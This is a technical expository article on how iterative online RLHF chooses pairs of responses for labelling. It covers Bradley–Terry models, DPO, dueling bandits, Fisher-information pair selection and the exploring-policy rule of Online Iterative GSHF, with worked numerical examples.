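# Pairing an exploiting response with an exploring response in iterative online RLHF

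## How iterative online RLHF collects pairs of responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training on thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to write responses that people prefer. RLHF uses comparisons instead of scores because, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes, raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Training starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions, called the starting model or reference policy.

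In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training. Iterative online RLHF alternates between collecting and training. The model trains on the labels gathered so far, the updated model (or a variant of it) writes new responses, a judge labels them, and training resumes. Each label compares two responses, which can come from different sources. One can be the model's best current attempt at a good answer, while the other is chosen to make the comparison informative. Researchers disagree about how to choose the second response and whether it should differ in kind from the first.

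### One round of training

The literature treats a language model as a policy π, which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets out a protocol that later papers reuse. Training runs for T rounds, and each round goes as follows.

1. Draw m prompts at random from a fixed pool.
2. For each prompt, draw a response y₁ from a policy π₁ and a response y₂ from a policy π₂.
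3. Ask the judge which of the two is better, and record the answer.
4. Add the m labelled pairs to everything collected earlier, including any comparison dataset that existed before the first round.
5. Refit the model to the enlarged dataset, and use the result to set π₁ and π₂ for the next round.

The label budget for the whole run is mT. Rounds vary enormously in size. Anthropic and Meta ran roughly weekly rounds with crowdworkers, according to Xiong and colleagues, and Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and gathered about 1.4 million more. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use much smaller rounds, updating a Google DeepMind model after every 64 prompts.

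A model can act as the judge in place of a person. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels, so they used labels from a proxy reward model, a learned scorer that they trained on public preference data. Asghari and colleagues simulate their raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, so that the simulated preferences are more complex than the model being trained could produce itself.

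### From labels to a policy

Most of the theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The model assumes there are no cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Real preferences may contain cycles, and Dong and colleagues defend the model only as a useful approximation. Some recent work, such as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), drops the assumption and looks for an equilibrium of a game between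 two policies.

The standard reward estimate is the function that makes the observed labels on a set of pairs most probable. The formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of reward for that prompt. This is harmless because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows, two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

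Optimal in what sense, though? A policy that simply maximized the estimated reward would pile all its probability onto whichever response the estimate happens to overrate. Even an accurate reward can be a bad sole target: Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, whose maximizer tends to refuse every question. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

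J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and responses sampled from π. KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, and the KL weight β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. For each prompt, J rearranges to β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The same rearrangement gives the shortfall of any other policy: J(π*) − J(π) is β times its average divergence from π*.

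A small β makes the policy very sensitive to reward. If the rewards of two responses differ by 0.2, the judge prefers the better one only 55% of the time. But with β = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e², about 7.4, relative to the starting model. An error of 0.2 in the estimated reward would shift the odds just as far.

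Inserting the current reward estimate into the formula for π* gives the greedy policy, the one that would be optimal if the estimate were true. (It still spreads its probability over many responses, so "greedy" here does not mean deterministic.) Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

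r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two responses. Put the policy in training where π* stands, write y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, and the maximum-likelihood fit becomes a loss on the policy itself:

L(π) = −Σ log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

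Each gradient step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward currently ranks incorrectly. Minimizing the loss exactly would give the greedy policy without a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues draw both responses from the starting model, once, before training. The iterative version repeats the fit as new pairs come in, which requires choosing a π_ref for each round after the first. Some variants reset it to the previous round's policy. Xiong and colleagues keep the original starting model throughout. They argue that if the reference moves, the small changes permitted in each round add up, and training ends up optimizing something close to the reward without the penalty.

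### Why the two policies are a free choice

Neither the likelihood nor the DPO loss contains π₁ or π₂. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of a label depends only on the prompt and the two responses, so a labelled pair is a valid observation whether the responses came from the current model, an old checkpoint or a competitor's product. The pairs sent to the judge can also differ from the pairs used to update the policy. In the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them chosen at random. The policy then trains on that pair and on a second pair, made up of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen.

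The choice does affect which reward differences can be estimated accurately from the data. Xiong and colleagues report that the divergence from the starting model could exceed 25 in Anthropic's early RLHF runs. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained model is about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model. A dataset of pairs from the starting model alone would practically never contain such a response, so its reward would have to be extrapolated from other responses.

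Drawing both responses from the latest policy fixes that mismatch. However, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) explains that this sampling explores only through the policy's own randomness, so the best response may never come up for comparison if the policy gives it a tiny probability.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, sort the existing answers into symmetric rules, which sample the same policy twice, and non-symmetric rules, which use two different ones. In a little more detail, the main options are these:

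- Sample the current policy twice and rely on its randomness.
- Pair the greedy policy with a second policy chosen for how uncertain its comparison with the first one is. Xiong and colleagues call the first the main agent and the second the enhancer.
- Pair the greedy policy with the starting model and add nothing else, as in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025).
- Train the policy itself to be optimistic. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common form, which adds a bonus α·G(π) to the training objective, where α is the optimism weight. The partner may be the same policy or the starting model.
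- Pair the current policy with a cheap variation on itself. Anthropic used checkpoints from different points in training, and Meta also changed the sampling temperature.
- Sample n responses, rank them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
- Explore first and exploit later: draw both responses from a fixed exploration policy for a set number of rounds, then both from the learned policy.

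*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs a response from an earlier version of the policy with one from an explorer. It chooses the explorer to reveal where the existing pairs least constrain how much the current policy and some alternative could disagree.

### The dueling-bandit ancestors

The problem of choosing what to compare is older than language models. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff of its pick. In a *dueling* bandit problem, it picks two options and sees only which one wins. The early motivation was web search, where an engine can mix the results of two ranking functions on one page. Users' clicks then reveal which ranking they prefer, but not how satisfied they were in absolute terms.

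Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, treat the ranking function as a point w in a space of parameters. Their algorithm compares w with w + δu, where u is a random direction and δ a step size. If the perturbed point wins, w moves in direction u, by a step that can be smaller or larger than δ. If it loses, w doesn't change. The two points already have different roles, since w is the current best guess and w + δu tests whether direction u is an improvement. Averaged over many random directions, the wins and losses approximate a gradient, although no single comparison measures one.

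They measure performance by regret. Each point shown adds the probability that the best point would beat it, minus one half, and regret is the sum over both points in all T comparisons. A small δ gives a poor signal, so the part of their bound that comes from noise in the estimated direction grows like √T/δ. Another part grows like δT, partly because every perturbed ranking goes to a real user and a distant one can be noticeably worse. Setting δ proportional to T^(−1/4) balances the two parts and gives total regret of order T^(3/4), so the average regret per comparison shrinks to zero, but slowly.

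A random perturbation ignores what the learner already knows. With a finite set of options, known as arms, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, choose both sides deliberately. Their algorithm, RUCB, keeps a table of wins and computes for each pair of arms an optimistic estimate of the chance that i beats j:

u_ij = (i's share of wins against j) + √(α·ln t / n_ij),

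where n_ij counts their past comparisons and t is the current time step. The second term is an optimism bonus: it is large for pairs with few comparisons and shrinks as they accumulate. An arm can be champion if its optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every rival, and RUCB picks one such arm at random. The challenger is then the arm with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion.

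Suppose α = 0.51 and an arm has won 3 of 10 comparisons with some rival by step 100. Its bonus is about 0.48 and its optimistic estimate is about 0.78, so it can still be champion. If it has won 30 of 100 by step 1,000, its win rate is still 30%, but the additional comparisons have reduced the bonus to 0.19 and the estimate to just under 0.49, which disqualifies it.

RUCB requires only that some arm beats every other arm more than half the time, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. Its regret grows like K log T for K arms and T comparisons, and *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) cites earlier proofs that this rate is the best possible. The method does not transfer directly to language models, which have so many possible responses that almost every pair would have no recorded comparisons. But the idea of pairing a plausible winner with the opponent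 most likely to beat it still applies.

### Whose mistakes count

Zoghi and colleagues define regret as the average shortfall of the two arms being compared, so it is zero only when the best arm is compared with itself. But comparing an arm with itself yields no information. RUCB therefore sets an arm's chance of beating itself at exactly 1/2, so that it compares the champion with itself only when no other arm has an optimistic estimate above 1/2 of its chance of beating the champion.

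A different accounting removes the conflict. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, define strong regret, which charges for both options in a pair, and weak regret, which charges only for the better one. Under weak regret, a learner that always includes the best arm pays nothing for its partner, however bad. In search, strong regret is the natural measure, since users see results from both rankings. (The distinction need not change the rates: under the assumptions of Yue and colleagues, their algorithms achieve the same bounds for both measures up to constant factors.)

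Most arguments for unequal roles in RLHF rest on something close to the weak version. Xiong and colleagues measure only the main agent, by the gap J(π*) − J(π₁), and at the end they keep the best main agent from all the rounds. They say this gives them much freedom in choosing the enhancer, because its own shortfall isn't counted. The only loss from a poor exploring response is then the label used on it. Asghari and colleagues similarly separate the responses they collect from the policy they evaluate. For variety, they generate responses for labelling by sampling from the five most likely tokens at each step, but they score the policy by always taking the single most likely token, on prompts it never trained on.

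This seems right when paid raters or a proxy reward model judge the responses. It is much less obviously right when a chat service shows its own users two answers and asks them to choose. Those users came for help, and one of the two answers they read is the exploring response. The service is then in the search engine's position, and an exploring policy that writes nonsense gives users a useless answer in every round.

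A guarantee for one policy doesn't automatically cover the other. The online regret theorem of Wu and colleagues shows that the exploring policy's total shortfall, the sum of J(π*) − J(π₂), grows only logarithmically in T. This is more reassuring for a service whose users see the exploring response, but it leaves open how good the exploiting policy is. The theorem of Xiong and colleagues covers the exploiting policy but leaves open how good the exploring policy is.

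## How much one comparison reveals about the optimal policy

A rule for choosing the exploring response needs a measure of how much a label on a given pair would teach. Statisticians who design experiments use the Fisher information for this, and it takes a simple form if the reward is linear. In that case, each response has a feature vector φ(x, y) of d numbers, and the reward is their weighted sum, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. For a language model, researchers usually get φ by removing the last layer of the pretrained model (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

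### The Fisher information of one comparison

Write z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) for the feature difference of a pair. Under Bradley–Terry, y₁ wins with probability p = σ(θ·z). Let o be 1 if y₁ wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label is o·log p + (1 − o)·log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to θ simplifies to (o − p)·z. The Fisher information is the average, over the two possible labels, of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Since o − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), the result is

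I(z) = p(1 − p)·z zᵀ.

Information from independent comparisons adds up. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) points out that, with many labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. Along a direction u, one comparison contributes p(1 − p)·(z·u)², which is zero for every u perpendicular to z. So each label gives information about only one combination of weights, and a learner needs at least d comparisons in different directions to estimate all d weights.

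The matrix z zᵀ depends only on how the two responses differ. If both are equally polite, politeness cancels, and the label gives no information about how much the judge values it. If the responses are identical, z is zero and the label gives no information at all, as when a dueling bandit compares an arm with itself. This problem arises when a policy that has become nearly deterministic supplies both responses, because its two samples often share most of their features.

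The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred and approaches zero when one is almost certain to be preferred. For a fixed z, it depends on the reward gap as follows.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Labels needed to match one label at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
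| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 750 |

At a gap of 8, a win for the favourite contributes only 0.0003·z to the gradient. An upset would contribute almost all of z, but happens only about once in 3,000 comparisons. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

Increasing one factor tends to reduce the other, since responses that differ more in their features tend to differ more in reward. Suppose a pair differs by s in one feature whose true weight is 1. The reward gap is then s, and the information about that weight is s²·p(1 − p). This information rises from 0.20 at s = 1 to a peak of 0.44 near s = 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.02 at s = 8. Pairing the best and worst of n responses widens the contrast, so it can either increase or decrease the information.

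Shen and colleagues tested whether both factors matter in practice. They compared several rules for selecting pairs to label, using responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and open-source reward models as judges. One rule maximized the determinant of the summed Fisher information. Others used only the feature differences, or only how close p was to one half. The Fisher rule and a variant that also counts past labels produced the best reward models and the steadiest training. They evaluated each reward model on how well it ranked 500 responses per prompt and picked the best one, so the results don't show how a policy trained on the same labels would perform.

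### Scoring a new pair against the past ones

What a pair is worth also depends on what earlier labels have already covered. Xiong and colleagues summarize the n past comparisons in a matrix

Σ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps Σ invertible. They then score a new pair by the length of its feature difference in the norm of Σ⁻¹:

‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

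The score ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} limits how much two candidate weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂ can disagree about the reward gap of a new pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that disagreement is at most ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} times ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_Σ. Apart from the λ term, ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_Σ is the square root of their summed squared disagreements about the reward gaps of past pairs. A high score means that two reward functions could agree closely on every pair labelled so far and still differ on the new one.

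If the true weights θ* satisfy ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c, where θ̂ is the estimate and c the confidence radius, then the estimated reward gap of a pair is wrong by at most c times its score, c·‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}. This product is the pair's error bar. For the maximum-likelihood fit to a fixed dataset, Zhu and colleagues' bound implies a radius of order √(d + log(1/δ)), valid with probability 1 − δ. The radius doesn't grow with the number of labels, while Σ does, so the error bars shrink in every direction that the pairs keep covering.

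For example, let the first feature measure how detailed a response is and the second how informal it is, and let Σ = diag(100, 4). This is roughly what a learner would have after 100 pairs that differed by one unit of detail and 4 that differed by one unit of informality. A new pair that differs only in detail, with z = (1, 0), scores √(1/100) = 0.10. A pair with z = (0.2, 0.5) scores √(0.04/100 + 0.25/4), or about 0.25. The second pair's feature difference is only about half as long, but its label is more informative because most of the difference is in informality, which few labels have covered.

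Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p). This is harmless if all rewards are nearly equal, because p(1 − p) is then close to 1/4 for every pair. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) uses this assumption of indifference to reduce the logistic information matrix to the linear one. Omitting the factor is also convenient because p depends on the weights the learner is trying to find.

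Xiong and colleagues cite a lemma that limits how many pairs in any sequence can score above a given threshold. With two features, λ = 1 and feature differences no longer than 1, at most 283 pairs can score above 0.25, however long training lasts. The limit grows in proportion to the number of features, d.

### Reward information and policy information

A learner that always labels the pair with the highest score will end up with an accurate reward model, but this can be a wasteful way to find a good policy.

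Suppose the example has a third feature, equal to 1 if the response drifts into a language the user didn't write in and 0 otherwise. Let Σ = diag(100, 4, 1) and c = 0.5, and let the estimated weights be 0.1 on informality and −1.5 on drifting. The error bars then run from −0.15 to 0.35 for informality and from −2 to −1 for drifting.

At β = 0.1, one extra unit of informality would multiply the odds of a response by between e^(−1.5) and e^(3.5), or 0.2 to 33, so the optimal policy could be more or less informal than the starting model. Drifting would divide the odds by at least e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the starting model drifts in 10% of its responses, every policy that could still be optimal drifts in at most about one in 200,000.

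A pair that differs only in drifting has a score of 1, four times the score of the pair with z = (0.2, 0.5), so a learner that maximizes the score would label it first. The label would improve the reward model a good deal and change essentially nothing about what the policy writes. (The factor p(1 − p) doesn't fix this. At a gap of 1 or 2 the judge's labels are still fairly balanced.)

To measure what a label teaches about a decision, fix the direction v that the decision depends on. Adding z to the dataset reduces the squared uncertainty vᵀΣ⁻¹v by

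(vᵀΣ⁻¹z)² / (1 + zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

For informality, v = (0, 1, 0). The drifting pair does not reduce this uncertainty, while the pair with z = (0.2, 0.5, 0) reduces it from 0.25 to 0.235.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same distinction with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps on a grid that contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two routes could still be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions instead of four, one about the apple and one about the corn.

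*Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) studies a learner that tests options one at a time, sees noisy linear rewards, and must name the best option. It shows that an ideal learner would reduce its uncertainty only along the differences x* − x between the best option and each rival, with the most precise estimates for the rivals closest in reward. Even a low-reward option can be worth testing if its features help reduce that uncertainty. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) reports that designs built around such differences achieve nearly optimal sample complexity. It also covers the case in which the options the learner can test are not the ones it must rank. RLHF resembles that case, since the judge compares individual responses and the learner has to choose among policies.

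One could instead measure how much a label is expected to reveal about which policy is optimal. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) defines information gain this way for individual actions. Lindner and colleagues object that a distribution over all policies is usually impossible to compute, and that distinguishing two policies with almost equal returns is of little use. They select the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then the query most informative about that difference. The query need not compare the two policies' outputs.

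### The error that lowers the policy's value

The objective J makes it possible to say exactly which errors hurt. Let π̂ be the greedy policy for the estimated weights θ̂, and let φ(π) be the mean feature vector of responses sampled from π. The KL penalty doesn't involve the reward, so the true value of any policy differs from its estimated value by (θ* − θ̂)·φ(π). Under the estimated reward π̂ is optimal, and π* falls short of it by β·KL(π*, π̂). Combining these gives the identity on which Xiong and colleagues build their analysis:

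J(π*) − J(π̂) = (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(π*) − φ(π̂)) − β·KL(π*, π̂).

An error in the weights reduces the greedy policy's value only if it lies along the difference in mean features between the optimal and greedy policies. In the example, neither policy drifts, so a wrong weight on drifting has almost no effect on the greedy policy's value.

Nobody can sample from π*, so the judge never compares it with anything. What the learner can do is choose a comparison policy π₂ to supply the second response. The difference then splits into two parts:

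φ(π*) − φ(π̂) = [φ(π*) − φ(π₂)] − [φ(π̂) − φ(π₂)].

Pairs drawn from π̂ and π₂ have an average feature difference of φ(π̂) − φ(π₂). After n such pairs, the score of that direction is at most about 1/√n, so ordinary training is enough to shrink it. There is no such guarantee for φ(π*) − φ(π₂). The error along that direction is at most c·‖φ(π*) − φ(π₂)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, and this bound stays large unless some of the collected pairs, from this run or an earlier dataset, cover the direction. Xiong and colleagues derive a bound of twice this quantity for a cautious algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, typically with the starting model as the comparison policy.

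The norm applies to the mean feature vector, so errors on individual responses can cancel. This makes it smaller than the average of the responses' individual scores.

Bounding the two brackets separately gives a somewhat looser result than necessary. If π₂ is the starting model, which drifts in 10% of its responses, each bracket has a component of −0.1 along the drifting feature. These components cancel in the identity, but when the brackets are bounded separately, an uncertainty of 0.5 in the feature's weight can add as much as 0.05 to each bound. A comparison policy that already avoids drifting would not add this error, which is one reason to prefer a comparison policy that matches the learner on everything already settled.

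Fitting the observed comparisons well is not enough. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which the maximum-likelihood weights converge in the Σ norm, but the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every dataset size above one. The Σ norm gives almost no weight to directions that the data rarely cover, and in such a direction the estimate can overrate a bad response. (Their policy has no KL penalty, which makes it easier to exploit an overrated response.)

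### Where the exponential in the reward range comes from

Because Σ ignores p(1 − p), a proof that relies on Σ has to account for lopsided comparisons in some other way. The standard way is to assume the worst. Xiong and colleagues assume that the weight vector has length at most B and define

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward gap of B. They use γ as a floor on how informative a comparison can be, and the confidence radius grows like 1/γ. The number of labels their exploring algorithm needs for a shortfall of ε is of order d²/(γ²ε²). Raising B from 1 to 4 multiplies this by about 124. Raising it from 1 to 8 multiplies it by about 340,000.

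*Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to converting win probabilities into rewards. Labels are direct evidence about the probability of winning, and an error in that probability must be divided by the slope of the logistic function, again p(1 − p), to get the error in reward. At a reward gap of 8, estimating the probability to within 0.0001 takes about 33,000 labels. The resulting error in reward is still about 0.3, enough to change the odds in the optimal policy by a factor of 20 when β is 0.1.

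Comparing responses against a weak partner reveals little about which good response is better. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 9. Against a partner with a reward of 0, they win 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, and it would take a huge number of labels to tell which is better. When they are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, which takes far fewer labels to detect.

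Work on logistic bandits, where a learner shows one option and sees a yes or a no, suggests that the exponential comes partly from the proofs and not only from the problem. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) defines κ as the largest value of 1/σ′ over all options and plausible weights, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. An advertisement that one viewer in a thousand clicks already gives a κ of about 1,000. Earlier regret bounds were proportional to κ because they combined the curve's steepest slope with its flattest, although the two occur at different points. The paper uses the slope at each option instead, which confines κ to a term that grows much more slowly than √T.

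Their improvement doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. They measure regret in click probability, so a wrong weight adds little regret where the curve is flat, because it hardly changes the click rate. RLHF measures regret in reward, and an error of 0.3 in reward can add 0.3 to the regret even if it barely affects which response wins. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the exponential is a real limitation of existing algorithms, which their own algorithm removes by periodically upgrading the partner. The worst case requires the algorithm to collect lopsided pairs, though. If both responses are usually good, p(1 − p) stays near 1/4 for most labels, and a bound based on γ is far too pessimistic for that run.

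The KL weight introduces a separate exponential factor. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, first analyze a learner that samples only from the greedy policy and sees numerical rewards between 0 and 1, so the logistic function is not involved. Their regret bound still contains the factor e^(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1. When β is small, two greedy policies from different rounds can assign very different probabilities to the same response, so data from one may provide little information about the other's responses.

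### When the features are not linear or not fixed

For a nonlinear reward model, the Fisher information keeps its form, but z becomes the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the model's parameters. In DPO this is β times the gradient of log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x). This gradient has one entry per parameter, so for a model with billions of parameters the full matrix Σ is too large to store or invert. The gradient also changes whenever the parameters do, so a matrix computed in an early round is out of date in later ones.

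Using only the last layer's features keeps the matrix manageable, and a learner can recompute them for old pairs after each update. But Σ then measures uncertainty about the weights and not about the features. If a correct proof and one with a sign error halfway through have almost identical features, the pair scores near zero and the learner never selects it for labeling, although a label would reveal what the reward model is missing. The error bars are also invalid, because no choice of weights reproduces the judge's preferences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, can train φ along with the last layer, but they hold φ fixed to simplify the theory.

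Wang and colleagues use a version of the score that doesn't assume linearity. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of reward functions in a class, of the pair's disagreement about the new comparison to their disagreement about past ones. For linear rewards with unrestricted weights, this reduces to ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The worst-case sum of the squared scores over T rounds, with each capped at 1, is the eluder dimension of the class, which can be very large for rich classes. Computing the score for a neural network would require searching over all the networks that fit the past labels. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem, and say that practitioners instead use heuristics such as the spread of predictions among several separately trained reward models.

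The last-layer shortcut worked in experiments by Shen and colleagues, who retrained a small network on top of fixed embeddings after every batch of labels. They conjecture that it worked because a large language model's embeddings are already close to linear features for reward, and they caution that the method depends on a well-trained embedding.

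## Pairing the greedy policy with the policy it is most uncertain about

The errors that lower the greedy policy's value lie along the difference in mean features between it and the optimal policy π*, which the learner cannot sample. But the learner can work out which policies might still be better than the greedy one given the labels so far, and with high probability π* is among them. Its uncertainty about the candidate it is least sure about is then an upper limit on its uncertainty about π*, and comparing that candidate with the greedy policy reduces the uncertainty.

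Xiong and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Online Iterative GSHF (Gibbs sampling from human feedback). Option I uses the starting model as the exploring policy and relies on a diverse initial dataset. Option II needs no such dataset, because it searches for a new exploring policy in every round.

### One round of Option II

1. Fit the reward weights θ̂ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
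2. Compute the greedy policy π₁ for θ̂.
3. Consider every policy π that satisfies β·KL(π, π₁) ≤ c·‖φ(π) − φ(π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, and choose as π₂ the one with the largest right-hand side.
4. For each of m prompts, sample a response from π₁ and one from π₂, collect the label, and add the pair to Σ.

Both sides of the condition are sums over the round's prompts. Xiong and colleagues interpret the left side as the penalty for moving away from π₁ and the right side as the information gained by doing so. More literally, the left side is the estimated shortfall of π, because π would fall short of π₁ by exactly β·KL(π, π₁) if the estimated reward were true. The right side is the error bar on the difference in mean reward between the two policies. A policy therefore qualifies if its error bar is at least as large as its estimated shortfall, so it could still be as good as π₁ or better.

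In the three-feature example from the previous section, β = 0.1, c = 0.5 and Σ = diag(100, 4, 1) for detail, informality and drifting into another language. Suppose that responses are either formal or informal, and that the greedy policy writes informally half the time. A policy that always writes informally, and is otherwise the same, has an estimated shortfall of 0.1·log 2 = 0.069. This is below its error bar of 0.125, so the policy qualifies, as does one that never writes informally. If the entry for informality in Σ grows from 4 to 64, a policy qualifies only if its share of informal responses is between 21% and 79%. At 400, the range narrows to between 38% and 62%.

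Without the condition, the search would choose a policy that drifts in every response, because drifting is the feature whose weight is most uncertain. The greedy policy drifts in about one response in 29 million. A policy that differs from it only by drifting more often meets the condition as long as it drifts in no more than about one response in 74,000. This stops the learner from using most of its labels to estimate a weight that has no effect on what it will write. The safeguard is imperfect because the condition applies to the policy as a whole. A policy that always writes informally has some allowance left over (0.069 against 0.125), which lets it drift in about 4% of its responses and so slightly increase the total uncertainty.

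### Why both policies approach the optimal one

Provided that the true weights θ* lie within the confidence radius c, π* always qualifies. It is at least as good as π₁ by definition, so by the identity from the previous section,

0 ≤ J(π*) − J(π₁) = (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(π*) − φ(π₁)) − β·KL(π*, π₁).

The first term on the right is at most c·‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. Moving the KL term to the other side gives the condition in step 3. Xiong and colleagues set c to order √(d·log(T/δ))/γ, which keeps θ* within the radius in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

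The same identity limits how bad the exploring policy can be. For any π₂ that qualifies,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)) + β·KL(π₂, π₁),

and each of the two terms is at most the error bar of π₂. The exploring policy is therefore worse than the greedy one by no more than twice its error bar. As labels accumulate and the error bars shrink, the values of both policies approach J(π*). And since a policy's shortfall equals β times its divergence from π*, the policies themselves approach π* too.

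### The guarantee

The theorem for Option II concerns a learner that starts with no labels. The learner uses m = d/(γ²ε²) prompts per round, where d is the number of features and γ is a lower bound on how informative a comparison can be. It runs for about d rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the greedy policy from at least one round has a shortfall of order ε or less. Multiplying the prompts per round by the number of rounds gives a total of order d²/(γ²ε²) labels, as in the previous section.

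The proof starts from the identity above, which bounds the shortfall of π₁ by c·‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. This bound can't be computed because it involves π*. But π* qualifies, and π₂ is the qualifying policy with the largest error bar, so the shortfall is also at most c·‖φ(π₂) − φ(π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The rule chooses π₂ this way to replace π* in the bound with a policy the learner can sample.

The last step shows that this bound cannot stay large in every round. Whenever π₁ and π₂ differ in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered, the new pairs multiply the determinant of Σ by a large factor. But the logarithm of the determinant can grow only in proportion to d·log T, so after about d·log T rounds, at least one round must have compared the policies in a direction that earlier rounds had already covered with about m pairs. The score in that round is of order 1/√m. Multiplying it by c gives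 a shortfall of order √(d/(γ²m)), which equals ε for the stated m.

The theorem doesn't identify which round succeeds, so Xiong and colleagues use a validation set to choose among the greedy policies. The theorem's numbers of rounds and prompts are also far larger than those of any practical run. With 4,096 features, a weight vector of length at most B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 44,000 rounds of 10.6 million prompts each, ignoring constant factors, while the experiments described below use three rounds. The theorem does show that the learner can succeed without a dataset that already covers the optimal policy, and that the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of possible responses.

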